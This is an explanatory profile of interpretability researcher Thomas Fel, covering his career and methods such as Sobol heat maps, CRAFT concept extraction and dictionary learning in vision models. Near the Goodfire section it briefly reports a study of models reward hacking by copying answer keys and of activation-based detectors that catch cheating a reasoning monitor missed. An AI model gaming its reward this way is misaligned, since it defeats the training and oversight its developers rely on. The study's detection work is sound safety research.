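# Thomas Fel: career and research, from heat maps to the geometry of concepts

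## Who is Thomas Fel, and where has he worked?

Thomas Fel is a French computer scientist who studies how artificial neural networks process images. He works at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models and sells tools for doing so. His field is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. In his doctoral work he usually called it explainability.

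A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on a great many examples, and programmers don't set them individually. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but that doesn't explain what the weights do together. Fel has been trying to explain this for vision models, the networks that handle images, since his first papers in 2021. He began with heat maps laid over pictures, moved on to methods that extract the visual patterns a network relies on, and now studies how a network arranges those patterns geometrically. In May 2026, he wrote on X that this "neural geometry" had been his obsession for years.

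### One photograph, three terms

ResNet50 is a standard neural network for naming the main object in a picture. It receives a photograph, such as one of a rabbit in long grass, as a grid of colour values and passes it through about fifty layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation for that input. Near the end, ResNet50 produces a list of 2,048 numbers for each of 49 regions of the picture. Researchers treat each of these lists as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where pieces of different photographs that produce similar numbers lie close together. From the last of these activations, the network computes a score for every category it can name, and "rabbit" should get the highest.

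An attribution method scores each part of the input by its influence on that output. A simple version covers one small square of the photograph with grey, runs the network again and records how far the rabbit score drops. Repeating this for every square and colouring the picture by the size of the drop gives a heat map. If the map is brightest over the rabbit's head, a person can tell that the head mattered, but not whether the network responded to the ears, the eye or the texture of the fur.

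In Fel's field, a concept is a recurring pattern in a network's activations that a person can recognise. To find concepts, a researcher collects the activations for pieces of many photographs of one subject, such as rabbits, and looks for patterns they share. Fel announced CRAFT, a method of this type, in 2023. In his example, which used ResNet50 and rabbits, the most important concepts were eyes, ears and fur. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), he described the change from heat maps to concepts as a move from "where" a model's attention falls to "what" it perceives.

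### Toulouse, the railway and Brown

Fel took an engineering degree in computer science and applied mathematics at INSA Toulouse, one of France's national institutes of applied sciences. He stayed in the city for his doctorate. SNCF, the French national railway company, sponsored it, according to the Serre Lab's *Thomas Fel*, a staff page from his first year as a doctoral student. He was already working on explainability and on ways to measure the quality of explanations. The applications in his thesis include FRSign, a dataset of French railway signals, on which he trained and evaluated models. In the thesis's French summary, he also lists the certification of AI systems for critical uses among the reasons to want explanations.

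He was based at ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, which brings together universities, public laboratories and companies around Toulouse for AI research. He also worked with the DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) team, part of a French-Canadian programme that develops machine learning for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and trains.

Fel defended the thesis on 25 July 2024 in the Doctoral School of Mathematics, Computer Science and Telecommunications of Toulouse. The thesis had one director, Thomas Serre, who is a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Brown University in Rhode Island and holds an international chair at ANITI, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Thomas Serre*. Serre's two posts explain why the doctorate spanned France and the United States, where Fel spent part of it in Serre's laboratory at Brown. The doctoral school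 was in Toulouse, although short biographies often give only "PhD at Brown" and Fel's own Bluesky profile has "PhD @Brown".

George Alvarez, who studies human vision at Harvard, and Céline Hudelot of Centrale Paris reviewed the manuscript for the jury. Ruth Fong of Princeton, Robert Geirhos of Google and Rufin VanRullen of the French research agency CNRS served as examiners. A year later, Alvarez co-authored a paper with Fel about how vision models process shape.

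Serre, who trained as a neuroscientist, influenced Fel's early work. ML Anthology's *Fel, Thomas* lists 17 conference and workshop papers from 2021 to 2024, and Serre co-authored 13 of them. David Vigouroux and Rémi Cadène both worked on Fel's first listed paper, a heat-map method from 2021, and on several that followed. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Fel calls Vigouroux the initial spark of his time at the IRT, the technological research institute in Toulouse that hosts DEEL.

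Julien Colin led a 2022 study, with Fel, Cadène and Serre, that tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Agustin Picard, Louis Béthune and Thibaut Boissin worked with Fel on CRAFT in 2023, and he thanks all three as his companions. Béthune and Boissin also brought him into more mathematical work on networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Drew Linsley mentored him at Brown, and together they compared networks to human observers and to the visual cortex. The title of one joint paper, from 2023, states its finding: *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex*.

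The thesis itself runs from heat maps, which Fel found to be of little help to people in complex cases, to concepts.

### GoPro and Google

On Bluesky, Fel lists Google and the camera maker GoPro among his previous affiliations, and on X he also lists Google. He gives no dates or job titles for either. The Google connection is more visible in his publications. In 2024 he published two papers with Katherine Hermann, a researcher there, one on why networks learn shortcuts and one on which visual features are simple or complex for a network to compute. Shortcuts are easy cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data, such as grass behind a rabbit. In his thesis, Fel credits Hermann with letting him look ahead with confidence to what came after it.

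### Harvard

Fel then became a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. The institute announced his fellowship on 2 April 2024 (Kempner Institute, 2024), and he started that September, some weeks after his defence. Fellows set their own research agenda and receive a salary, research funds and mentorship for up to three years. According to the announcement, Fel wanted to learn why vision models handle new images so well, how closely they align with human vision, and what they might reveal about human intelligence.

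His advisers at Harvard were Talia Konkle, who studies vision in the human brain, Demba Ba, an electrical engineer, and Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist known for his work on data visualisation. Ba had the most influence on the direction of the research. He is an expert in dictionary learning, a signal-processing technique that looks for a set of basic patterns that can be combined to approximate each observation. When it is applied to a neural network, the observations are activations and the patterns are candidate concepts. CRISP, a Harvard research group, lists Fel as one of the main researchers on this work, along with Valérie Costa, Sumedh Hindupur and Ekdeep Singh Lubana.

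Fel's publication list reflects his change of collaborators. Of the 14 entries for 2025 and 2026, Serre co-authored one, while Ba and Lubana co-authored six each. Konkle, Ba, Wattenberg and Lubana worked with Fel on his two largest projects of the period: archetypal sparse autoencoders, a more stable tool for finding concepts, and a long study of DINOv2, a widely used vision model from Meta. Fel gave special thanks to Binxu Wang, with whom he built the DINOv2 study "experiment after experiment".

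In his thesis, which he defended before arriving at Harvard, Fel had already shown that existing methods for extracting concepts amount to dictionary learning. He had also published on the same theme in 2023 with Serre, Béthune and others. He has nonetheless described the link between dictionary learning and interpretability as the big insight of his Harvard years. At Harvard he gained colleagues who knew the mathematics of dictionary learning well enough to ask what each method assumes about the data, and whether those assumptions hold inside a network.

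### What he says he is after

The fullest public account of his aims is an interview with Lang, *A Beautiful Puzzle*, which the Kempner Institute published on 27 February 2026, as he was preparing to leave. Fel prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box" for neural networks, because researchers can see all the weights, numbers and geometry inside but do not yet know what they mean. Researchers who treat a network as a black box naturally vary the input and watch the output, as many heat-map methods do. If the problem is instead to interpret what is already visible, it makes sense to work on the activations directly.

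Asked what success would look like, Fel said he would like to take the weights of a trained model and produce "a structured, minimal description of the computation it is performing". Researchers should be able to inspect that description, criticise it, and learn from it why the model makes a given prediction. A list of concepts falls well short of this. It can show that a network has patterns for ears, eyes and fur, but not how the network gets from those patterns to "rabbit".

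This is why he wants to turn from geometry to algorithm, the procedure that a network carries out. He compares a network to a program that writes itself during training, in a language nobody can read yet. In this comparison, the geometry that he and his colleagues described at Harvard is the syntax of the language, and the program is still unknown. He told Lang that he would continue the geometric work in parallel.

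Fel thinks the program might be short mainly because Mozes Jacobs, Fel and other colleagues showed that they could compress large vision models into a few recurrent blocks, groups of layers that run repeatedly, without losing much performance. He infers that the underlying algorithm is compact. However, a repeated block still contains many weights, and a person may not be able to follow a program even if it is short.

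He said that in the morning he believes what researchers learn about one network carries over to others, much as comparative anatomy finds the same structures in different species, but at night he fears they will have to start again with every new model. On the day of the interview he was hopeful, saying, "I think we're going to make it." His own central study isn't enough to support that optimistic view, because he and his colleagues spent three months inspecting a single model, and one model cannot show whether its geometry comes from learning in general or from the way its makers trained it.

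Human vision was prominent in the 2024 announcement but plays a much smaller part in these aims. When Lang asked how he combined computation with neuroscience, Fel cited dictionary learning, a mathematical method that both fields use.

### Goodfire

Fel left the fellowship well before its three-year limit. He told Lang that he chose Goodfire over other companies because it would let him continue his own research for at least three years. He also likes to follow people rather than companies, and his frequent co-author Lubana was already there. Fel called Lubana "a true genius" who might be among those who solve the puzzle. Goodfire was also small enough that one researcher could make a difference.

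He had joined by 7 May 2026, when the company published the opening statement of its research programme, *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Fel wrote it with Lubana, Atticus Geiger, Jack Merullo, Michael Byun, Owen Lewis and Thomas McGrath. They divide the study of a network into its representations (the form in which it holds information), its computations and its behaviour, and they argue that nobody can fully understand the computations without the representations. They compare the attempt to working out how a laptop sorts a list of numbers without knowing what bits are. The argument fits the order of Fel's own work, which has studied geometry first and algorithms second. It makes geometry necessary but leaves open how much of the algorithm geometry alone can explain, a limit that Fel and his co-authors accept when they call for studying both representations and computations.

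Later that month, Fel worked with Usha Bhalla, Can Rager and a dozen others at Goodfire on a paper about whether the field's standard tool for finding concepts can capture curved shapes. He also presented block-sparse featurizers, a tool for concepts that vary in several ways at once, with Byun and Matthew Kowal, a co-author since his Harvard years.

Fel's public work is about understanding models, not AI policy or the risks of AI. His closest connection to safety research is Goodfire's September 2026 paper *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which studies models that earn their training reward by cheating, such as by copying an answer key. Fel is one of its 18 authors but not one of the six core contributors. The team found a direction in activation space that goes with cheating and used it to build detectors. These caught cases that a second model had missed when reading the first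 model's written reasoning. Goodfire has since moved further into safety work. In November 2026 it became one of four outside groups in a pilot, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

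## What did his doctoral work find about heat maps?

Fel published his work on heat maps between 2021 and 2023. His current research uses other methods, and this earlier work explains why. He set out to make heat maps faster and more reliable, and by the field's usual measures he succeeded. He and his colleagues then tested whether heat maps helped people, and found a case where none of them did.

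### Sobol indices

Occlusion, the grey-square method described earlier, covers one region of a picture at a time, so it can miss regions that matter together. Covering one eye in a photograph of a face may barely change a network's score, while covering the eye and the mouth may change it a great deal. Nobody can try every combination of regions, because a picture cut into 64 regions has more than 10 billion billion combinations.

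Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a solution from sensitivity analysis. Physicists and economists use this branch of statistics to find out which inputs cause most of the variation in a model's output. Applied to a picture, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 11 by 11 regions and generate many masks. Each mask gives every region a random value between 0 and 1, which sets how far to darken it.
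2. Run the network on each masked picture and record its score for the category in question.
3. For each region, compare pairs of masked pictures that differ only in that region's value. Half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance that the region causes when everything else stays fixed.
4. Divide this by the variance of the score over all the masks. The result is the region's total Sobol index, which sets its colour on the heat map.

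As a smaller example, suppose a picture has two regions and a mask shows or hides each with probability one half. Let m1 be 1 when region 1 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and define m2 the same way for region 2. The network's score is 0.2·m1 + 0.6·m1·m2, so region 2 adds something only when region 1 is visible. The four equally likely scores are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1075.

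| Region that varies | Variance if the other is hidden | Variance if the other is visible | Average | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 0.79 |
| Region 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.42 |

Region 1 alone accounts for 58% of the variance, region 2 alone for 21%, and their interaction for the remaining 21%. The two total indices sum to 1.21 because a region's total index includes every interaction it takes part in, so this interaction is counted twice.

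Interactions also matter in real networks. Fel and colleagues used a test called Deletion, which turns pixels grey in order of their supposed importance and tracks how fast the network's score falls. On a version of ResNet50, total indices got 0.121 and indices that ignore interactions got 0.170, where lower is better.

Most of the computation goes into running the network once for every masked picture. Random masks cluster by chance and leave gaps elsewhere. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling takes the masks from a fixed sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly, so the estimates settle after fewer runs. The Sobol method needed 3,936 runs and 6.4 seconds to explain a picture, compared with 8,000 runs and 13.2 seconds for RISE, the leading method at the time among those that use only a network's outputs. After 1,000 runs, the Sobol method's ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.8 with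 its own ranking after 10,000 runs, while the same correlation for RISE was 0.65. The two methods use different formulas as well as different masks, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction comes from the sampling alone.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. In one test, a heat map passes if its hottest pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. With ResNet50 on a standard set of photographs, the Sobol method passed 89.6% of the time and RISE 86.4%. Their Deletion scores were 0.121 and 0.127, respectively. Grad-CAM, an older method that reads the network's activations, did slightly better than either on the box test, at 90.4%, and took 0.015 seconds. The Sobol method is therefore most useful when the activations are unavailable, for example when a company offers a model only through a web interface.

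### EVA

Any method that samples can miss a change that would alter the network's answer. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, presented EVA, the first attribution method guaranteed to cover an entire set of possible changes. EVA calculates upper and lower limits on the network's scores for every change to the pixels up to a chosen size. From these it works out how far another category's score could rise above that of the network's answer. It then repeats the calculation with one region held fixed, and the resulting drop is that region's importance. The importance score is still an estimate, because the calculated limits are looser than the true extremes. The full calculation also takes too much computation for large networks, so on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the team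 used sampling up to the network's second-to-last layer, which gives up the guarantee.

### Testing heat maps on people

Deletion and similar tests check a heat map against the network without involving people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) proposed judging an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps a person predict what the model will do with new images. They released the study in December 2021 and published it in 2022.

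The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After removing uncooperative participants, they analysed about 240 people for each of three sets of images. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Six groups also saw heat maps while studying, with a different method used for each group. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture regardless of the model, in case any map made people pay closer attention. Nobody saw a heat map while guessing, because it could give the answer away.

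In the first set, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second contained images of leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third contained ImageNet images of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which ResNet50 had misclassified. The table gives the participants' accuracy in the last session.

| Images | Without heat maps | With heat maps (six methods) | Methods that helped significantly |
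|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 67.9% to 84.1% | Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 79.5% to 86.3% | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 54.1% to 62.6% | None |

The results from the leaf task partly conflict with the conclusion of Fel's thesis that heat maps expose biases in simple cases but fail in complex ones. The task was hard for people with no training in botany, but heat maps still helped them, though less than in the husky task.

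Colin and colleagues found that scores on the Deletion test did not predict which heat maps would help. If anything, the maps that scored best tended to help less. This weakens the case for Sobol and EVA, which rested largely on such tests, although the study included neither method. The visual complexity of the maps also explained little. Their usefulness was most strongly linked to how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes has the same limit as the map of the rabbit's head, because it doesn't show what the network detects there. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the study used only three sets of images.

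Fel drew two hypotheses from the result. The first is that the models recognise objects so differently from people that they need training to recognise them more as people do. The second, which led him to concept extraction, is that heat maps reveal too little. The two are compatible, and he pursued both.

### Training networks to look where people look

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that the models were at fault. They first measured how far networks differ from people, using data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that help a computer partner recognise the object. The game had produced human importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. The team compared these with heat maps from 84 networks, on a scale where 100% means that a network agrees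 with people as much as people agree with each other.

No network scored above 38% for agreement with the human maps. The most accurate one, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of pictures correctly but scored only 22% for agreement, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People tend to click near the middle of a picture. The average of all the human maps, used as a guess for every picture, scored at least as well for agreement as half of the networks.

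The team then designed a training routine called the neural harmonizer. It penalises a network for wrong labels, as ordinary training does, and also for any difference between the human map and the network's own heat map, which records how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The routine rescales both maps to the same average and spread, keeps only the above-average areas, and compares them at several levels of blur, so that both rough location and finer detail count. For pictures without a human map, only the penalty for wrong labels applies.

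Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches, benefited most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Agreement also rose in the other three, and none lost accuracy.

Some of that rise is to be expected, because the training penalty targets the same kind of map that the agreement score uses. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. The team showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important pixels visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy improved much as people's did, although it was not trained to do this. These results show that a network can learn to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. However, the team did not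 repeat the earlier prediction study with harmonized networks, so they did not show that people understand these networks better.

### Does a more accurate network see more like a person?

The 2022 results suggested a trade-off, with the most accurate networks becoming less like people. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), which Fel co-wrote, found a similar pattern when comparing networks with the brain. The team used 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The more accurate networks made worse predictions. Six harmonized networks predicted this activity better than any of the others. The evidence was narrow, since each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the team found the same decline in three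 public datasets of recordings.

Serre's group has continued this work without Fel, and its newer results differ in one important respect. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks used to become more similar to primate vision as they became more accurate. On a public benchmark of neural recordings, this held until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, after which more accurate networks were less similar. The ClickMe comparison also has a turning point. Among networks past that point, neither size, training data nor type of architecture explained which ones were closer to people or monkeys.

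The networks in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so the comparisons can't show what causes the decline. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) isolated one possible factor, which is what a network is trained to do. Within each test, they kept the architecture and the data fixed and varied the balance between learning to label pictures and learning what pictures look like in general. On all six tests, including ClickMe, the most human-like networks were trained on a mixture of the two.

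*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested Fel's original hypothesis most closely. It analysed responses from 377 people who studied visual patterns that six vision transformers had learned, then either clicked where they expected a pattern to appear in a new picture or described it in words. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people did. People did better with networks that sort the world into the same broad categories as they do, which partly supports the idea that human-like models are easier to understand. Finer similarity to human perception made no such difference, and six networks are too few to settle the question.

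People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the patterns from DINOv2, the model that Fel studied at Harvard, but DINOv2 scored the lowest of the six on the clicking test. It scored 71, where chance is 50, while a similar-sized network trained on labelled pictures scored 86.

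## How did he move from heat maps to concepts?

In his thesis, Fel pursued his second hypothesis, that heat maps reveal too little, by moving from which parts of an image influence a network's output to what the network detects in them. Been Kim and colleagues had already introduced a way to measure how much a concept affects a network's output in 2018. A person had to choose the concept and collect example pictures of it, so the method could miss patterns nobody had thought to test. A year later, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues automated this step with ACE, which cuts pictures into segments, fills the area around each segment with a plain value and groups the segments' activations into clusters. But the filling can distort the activations, and each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows several things.

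### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, presented a method that avoids both problems. Their main example is the ImageNet category "chain saw", as recognised by a version of ResNet50. The method has six steps:

1. Collect pictures that the network labels "chain saw", whether or not the label is right, and cut crops from them.
2. Run each crop through the network up to a late layer and record its activation. The activations form the rows of a table, A.
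3. Find two smaller tables, U and V, with no negative entries, such that A ≈ UVᵀ. Each column of V is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop.
4. If a concept is hard to recognise, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat step 3 with their activations from an earlier layer.
5. Score each concept's importance to the output with Sobol indices.
6. Trace each concept back to the pixels and draw a heat map for it.

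In step 3, a computer holds one table fixed and adjusts the other to reduce the squared difference between A and UVᵀ. It then swaps the tables' roles and repeats until the error stops falling. Suppose activations had only three numbers and the method found two concepts, "blade" at (2, 0, 1) and "jeans" at (0, 3, 1). A crop with activation (2, 3, 2) contains one unit of each, and a crop with (4, 0, 2) contains two units of blade and no jeans. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only be added together. Without that rule, the method might describe a crop as a large amount of one pattern minus some of another, which is hard to picture. The rule also suits ResNet50, whose activations at these layers are never negative.

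For chain saws, the researchers found six concepts: the engine, the saw blade, the human head, vegetation, jeans and the tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. The researchers named each concept by looking at the crops that contained the most of it. The names are therefore interpretations, and the researchers acknowledged that some concepts are hard to label and that people may see in them what they expect to see.

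Step 4 is useful because the late layers of a classifier represent all the pictures in a category similarly, which can blend patterns that may still be separate in an earlier layer. Step 5 is necessary because a network can detect vegetation without using it to recognise a chain saw. This step uses the same calculation Fel had used for regions of a picture, but the random masks now scale the amounts of the concepts. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the resulting order lowered the network's scores faster than removing them in the order given by Kim's measure.

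Step 6 requires knowing how the amount of a concept changes when a pixel changes. Tracing this through every round of adjustment in step 3 would be slow, so the researchers used the conditions that any best fit must satisfy. These conditions must still hold after a small change in A, which determines how U must change.

In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced the label were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. Fel and his colleagues suggested that the network had mistaken the spacesuit for ski pants, which they could not have inferred from an ordinary heat map.

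### Did concepts help people?

The team tested CRAFT with the images and design of the earlier heat-map study. Some participants saw CRAFT's concepts with their heat maps, some saw the concepts alone, and others saw ACE's concepts. The table gives accuracy in the last of three sessions.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Best heat-map method | 84.1% | 86.3% | 62.6% |
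| ACE | 72.7% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85.1% | 89.4% | 53.3% |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 95.5% | 85.5% | 49.4% |

CRAFT clearly helped with the huskies and wolves. Over all three sessions, participants with the full method were 1.53 times as accurate as those without an explanation, compared with 1.34 times for Grad-CAM, the best of the heat maps. With the leaves, the full method did only slightly better than the best heat maps, at 1.15 times against 1.13.

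On the fox pictures, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and in the last session they did no better than chance. This is awkward for Fel's argument, because these pictures had led him to suspect that heat maps leave out the "what", which CRAFT was meant to supply. CRAFT may have found the wrong concepts for explaining these mistakes, or the missing "what" may not have been the main obstacle. Fel and colleagues concluded only that this case needs more work.

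They also tested step 4 on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. Each participant saw five crops and had to find the one from a different concept. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among the non-experts and from 70% to 75% among the experts, though the experts' improvement could easily be chance. In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept. Experts and non-experts alike chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence, since participants would probably choose a narrower group of similar pictures anyway.

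### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

CRAFT was one of several concept extraction methods that researchers had developed separately, with no agreed way to compare them. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that these methods all solve the same problem, dictionary learning. Each chooses U and V to make UVᵀ as close as possible to A, with V as the dictionary. The methods differ only in their constraints on the two tables.

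| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | Every crop has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | The concepts in V are at right angles to one another | The error is as low as possible, but amounts can be negative |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | U and V have no negative entries | A crop is a sum of several parts |
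| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, with few non-zero entries per row | A crop is a combination of a few concepts |

These constraints affect what a researcher can find. Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which activations vary most. If every picture of a dog shows its head, the head contributes little variation, and the method can miss it. Clustering can't represent a crop that shows both a head and grass.

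The shared formula also let the team compare the first three methods on the same measures. On ResNet50, principal component analysis reconstructed the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, followed by non-negative factorisation at 0.57 and clustering at 0.66. The team then repeated each extraction on different subsets of the pictures to see whether it found the same concepts. Clustering scored 0.08 (lower is more stable), non-negative factorisation 0.14 and principal component analysis 0.38. Fel and his colleagues chose non-negative factorisation as the best compromise, partly because people find its concepts easy to interpret.

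### Attribution applied to concepts

The second half of the paper deals with the importance of concepts. Attribution methods score the parts of an input, which need not be pixels. Once a researcher has described an activation by how much of each concept it contains, the remaining layers are a function of those amounts, so any attribution method can score the concepts. Kim's measure applies the gradient, the simplest type of heat map, to concepts, and CRAFT's applies Fel's own Sobol method. The team derived seven more measures in the same way.

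In the network's second-to-last layer, they could also prove which measures are best. There, the score for a category is a plain sum:

score = u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + uₖcₖ + b

Here uᵢ is the amount of concept i in the picture, cᵢ is the effect of one unit of it on the score, and b is a constant. Suppose that in a picture of a lemon the peel contributes 5 to the score, the wedge shape 2 and some leaves −1. Setting the amount of peel to zero lowers the score by exactly 5, whatever else is in the picture. The fastest way to lower the score is therefore to remove concepts in order of their contributions, from largest to smallest. Occlusion, RISE and two gradient-based methods all produce this order, so they are optimal on the concept version of the Deletion test and on two related tests. Sobol indices can produce a different order because they measure how much a concept makes the score vary but not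 in which direction. They would rank a contribution of −5 as high as one of 5.

"Optimal" here means optimal on scores such as Deletion. Fel's earlier study with Colin found that a good Deletion score did not predict whether a heat map would help people, and the proof gives no reason to expect a better score to predict this for concepts.

Fel still used attribution when he moved to concepts. CRAFT uses it twice, first to find which concepts affect the output and then to find where each one appears in the picture.

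Scoring concepts for individual pictures also let the team group the pictures in a category by the concept that mattered most to the network's answer. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The scores also suggested why the network made some mistakes. It may have called an orange a lemon because of the peel, and a cathedral roof a lemon because of its wedge shape.

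### MACO and Lens

Crops show a concept along with whatever else is in the photograph. Feature visualisation avoids this by generating a new picture that activates the concept as strongly as possible, but on large networks it tended to produce noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO to solve this. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes, which keeps the result close to natural images, and adjusts only the phases, because human vision is more sensitive to them. Fel and his colleagues combined MACO, concept extraction and importance scores in Lens, a public website where visitors can browse one ResNet50's most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

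### Why networks prefer some features

At Google, Fel and Katherine Hermann studied why a network relies on some patterns more than others, which a list of concepts doesn't explain. Researchers there usually call these patterns "features."

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They trained small networks on artificial data with two features. One feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time. The other did so only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input, and networks relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks. In a simplified mathematical model, the team proved that a purely linear network doesn't have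 the bias, while a network with one layer of ReLUs, a standard non-linear component, does.

They found the same tendency in photographs of birds against different backgrounds. A network trained to classify the birds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, the network did better on birds whose background suggested the wrong answer.

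### Measuring the complexity of a feature

In the artificial data, the researchers had decided which feature was easy. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) measured how hard each feature is to compute in a network trained on ordinary photographs.

The team used V-information, a variant of the standard measure of information that counts only what a decoder of limited power can extract. The standard measure ignores how hard that information is to extract. For example, encrypting a photograph destroys no information, because anyone with the key can recover the picture, but it makes a rabbit in it much harder to detect. The team's decoder was a linear probe, which predicts a feature's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. A feature's complexity is 1 minus its V-information averaged over the layers. If the feature's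 values have a variance of 1, the V-information at each layer is the share of that variance which the probe predicts.

For example, in a network with four layers, if the probe predicts 80%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the variance of a "sky" feature, its complexity is 1 − 0.925 = 0.075. If it predicts 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% for "whiskers", the complexity is 0.65. Both features are fully present by the last layer, but the network takes more steps to compute "whiskers".

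The team trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and got the features by applying non-negative factorisation to its second-to-last layer. The 1.2 million training pictures, with 49 regions each, gave about 58 million activations. From these the team extracted ten features per category, or 10,000 in total, which is about five times the number of neurons in the layer. When they replaced the activations with their reconstructions, the network gave the same answer more than 99% of the time.

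Nobody could inspect 10,000 features by hand, so the researchers grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of complexity. The simplest included colours such as sky and sea tones, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Those of medium complexity included trademarks, signs of low image quality and parts of people, although ImageNet has no category for people. The most complex included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

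Simple and complex features also pass through the network differently. Each block of a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, so information can pass through unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, this copy already carried nearly all the information after the third block. The network built up the 100 most complex features gradually over successive blocks.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of almost 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late a probe could detect it. The team measured each feature's importance to the model by its average contribution to the category scores, ignoring its sign. Importance had no clear relationship with complexity after the first of 90 passes through the training data, but by the end the important features were mostly simple.

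Each complex feature contributes little, but together they matter. When the researchers removed them progressively, starting with the most complex, performance fell noticeably. The researchers called them "support features". A short list of the most important concepts, such as the one for chain saws, therefore leaves out part of what the network uses.

Most surprisingly, the top 1% of features by importance became less complex during training, while average complexity rose early and then levelled off. It was as if the network were finding shorter ways to compute its most important features. Fel and colleagues compared this to sediment settling towards the bottom, which here means the early layers. The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the others because the measure assumes that every layer stores features in a form that a linear probe can read, which the researchers acknowledged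 is false early in training. Part of the apparent simplification may therefore be a change in how the network stores a feature rather than in how hard it is to compute. All these results also come from a single network.

### What the thesis left open

In the last chapter of his thesis, Fel wrote that it was uncertain whether researchers would ever fully understand these models. He thought attribution, concepts and feature visualisation each revealed part of how they work, and he presented Lens as a modest first attempt to combine them.

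He also criticised his field for its "dimensionality reduction disease", his term for the habit of summarising a network with fewer numbers than it uses. He argued that explanations should use more dimensions, and pointed out that Lens has over 10,000 concepts, many more than the number of dimensions in the layer they come from. Only the combined list is that large, since CRAFT describes each category with just a handful of concepts. Fel did not yet have a way to make such a large collection understandable as a whole.

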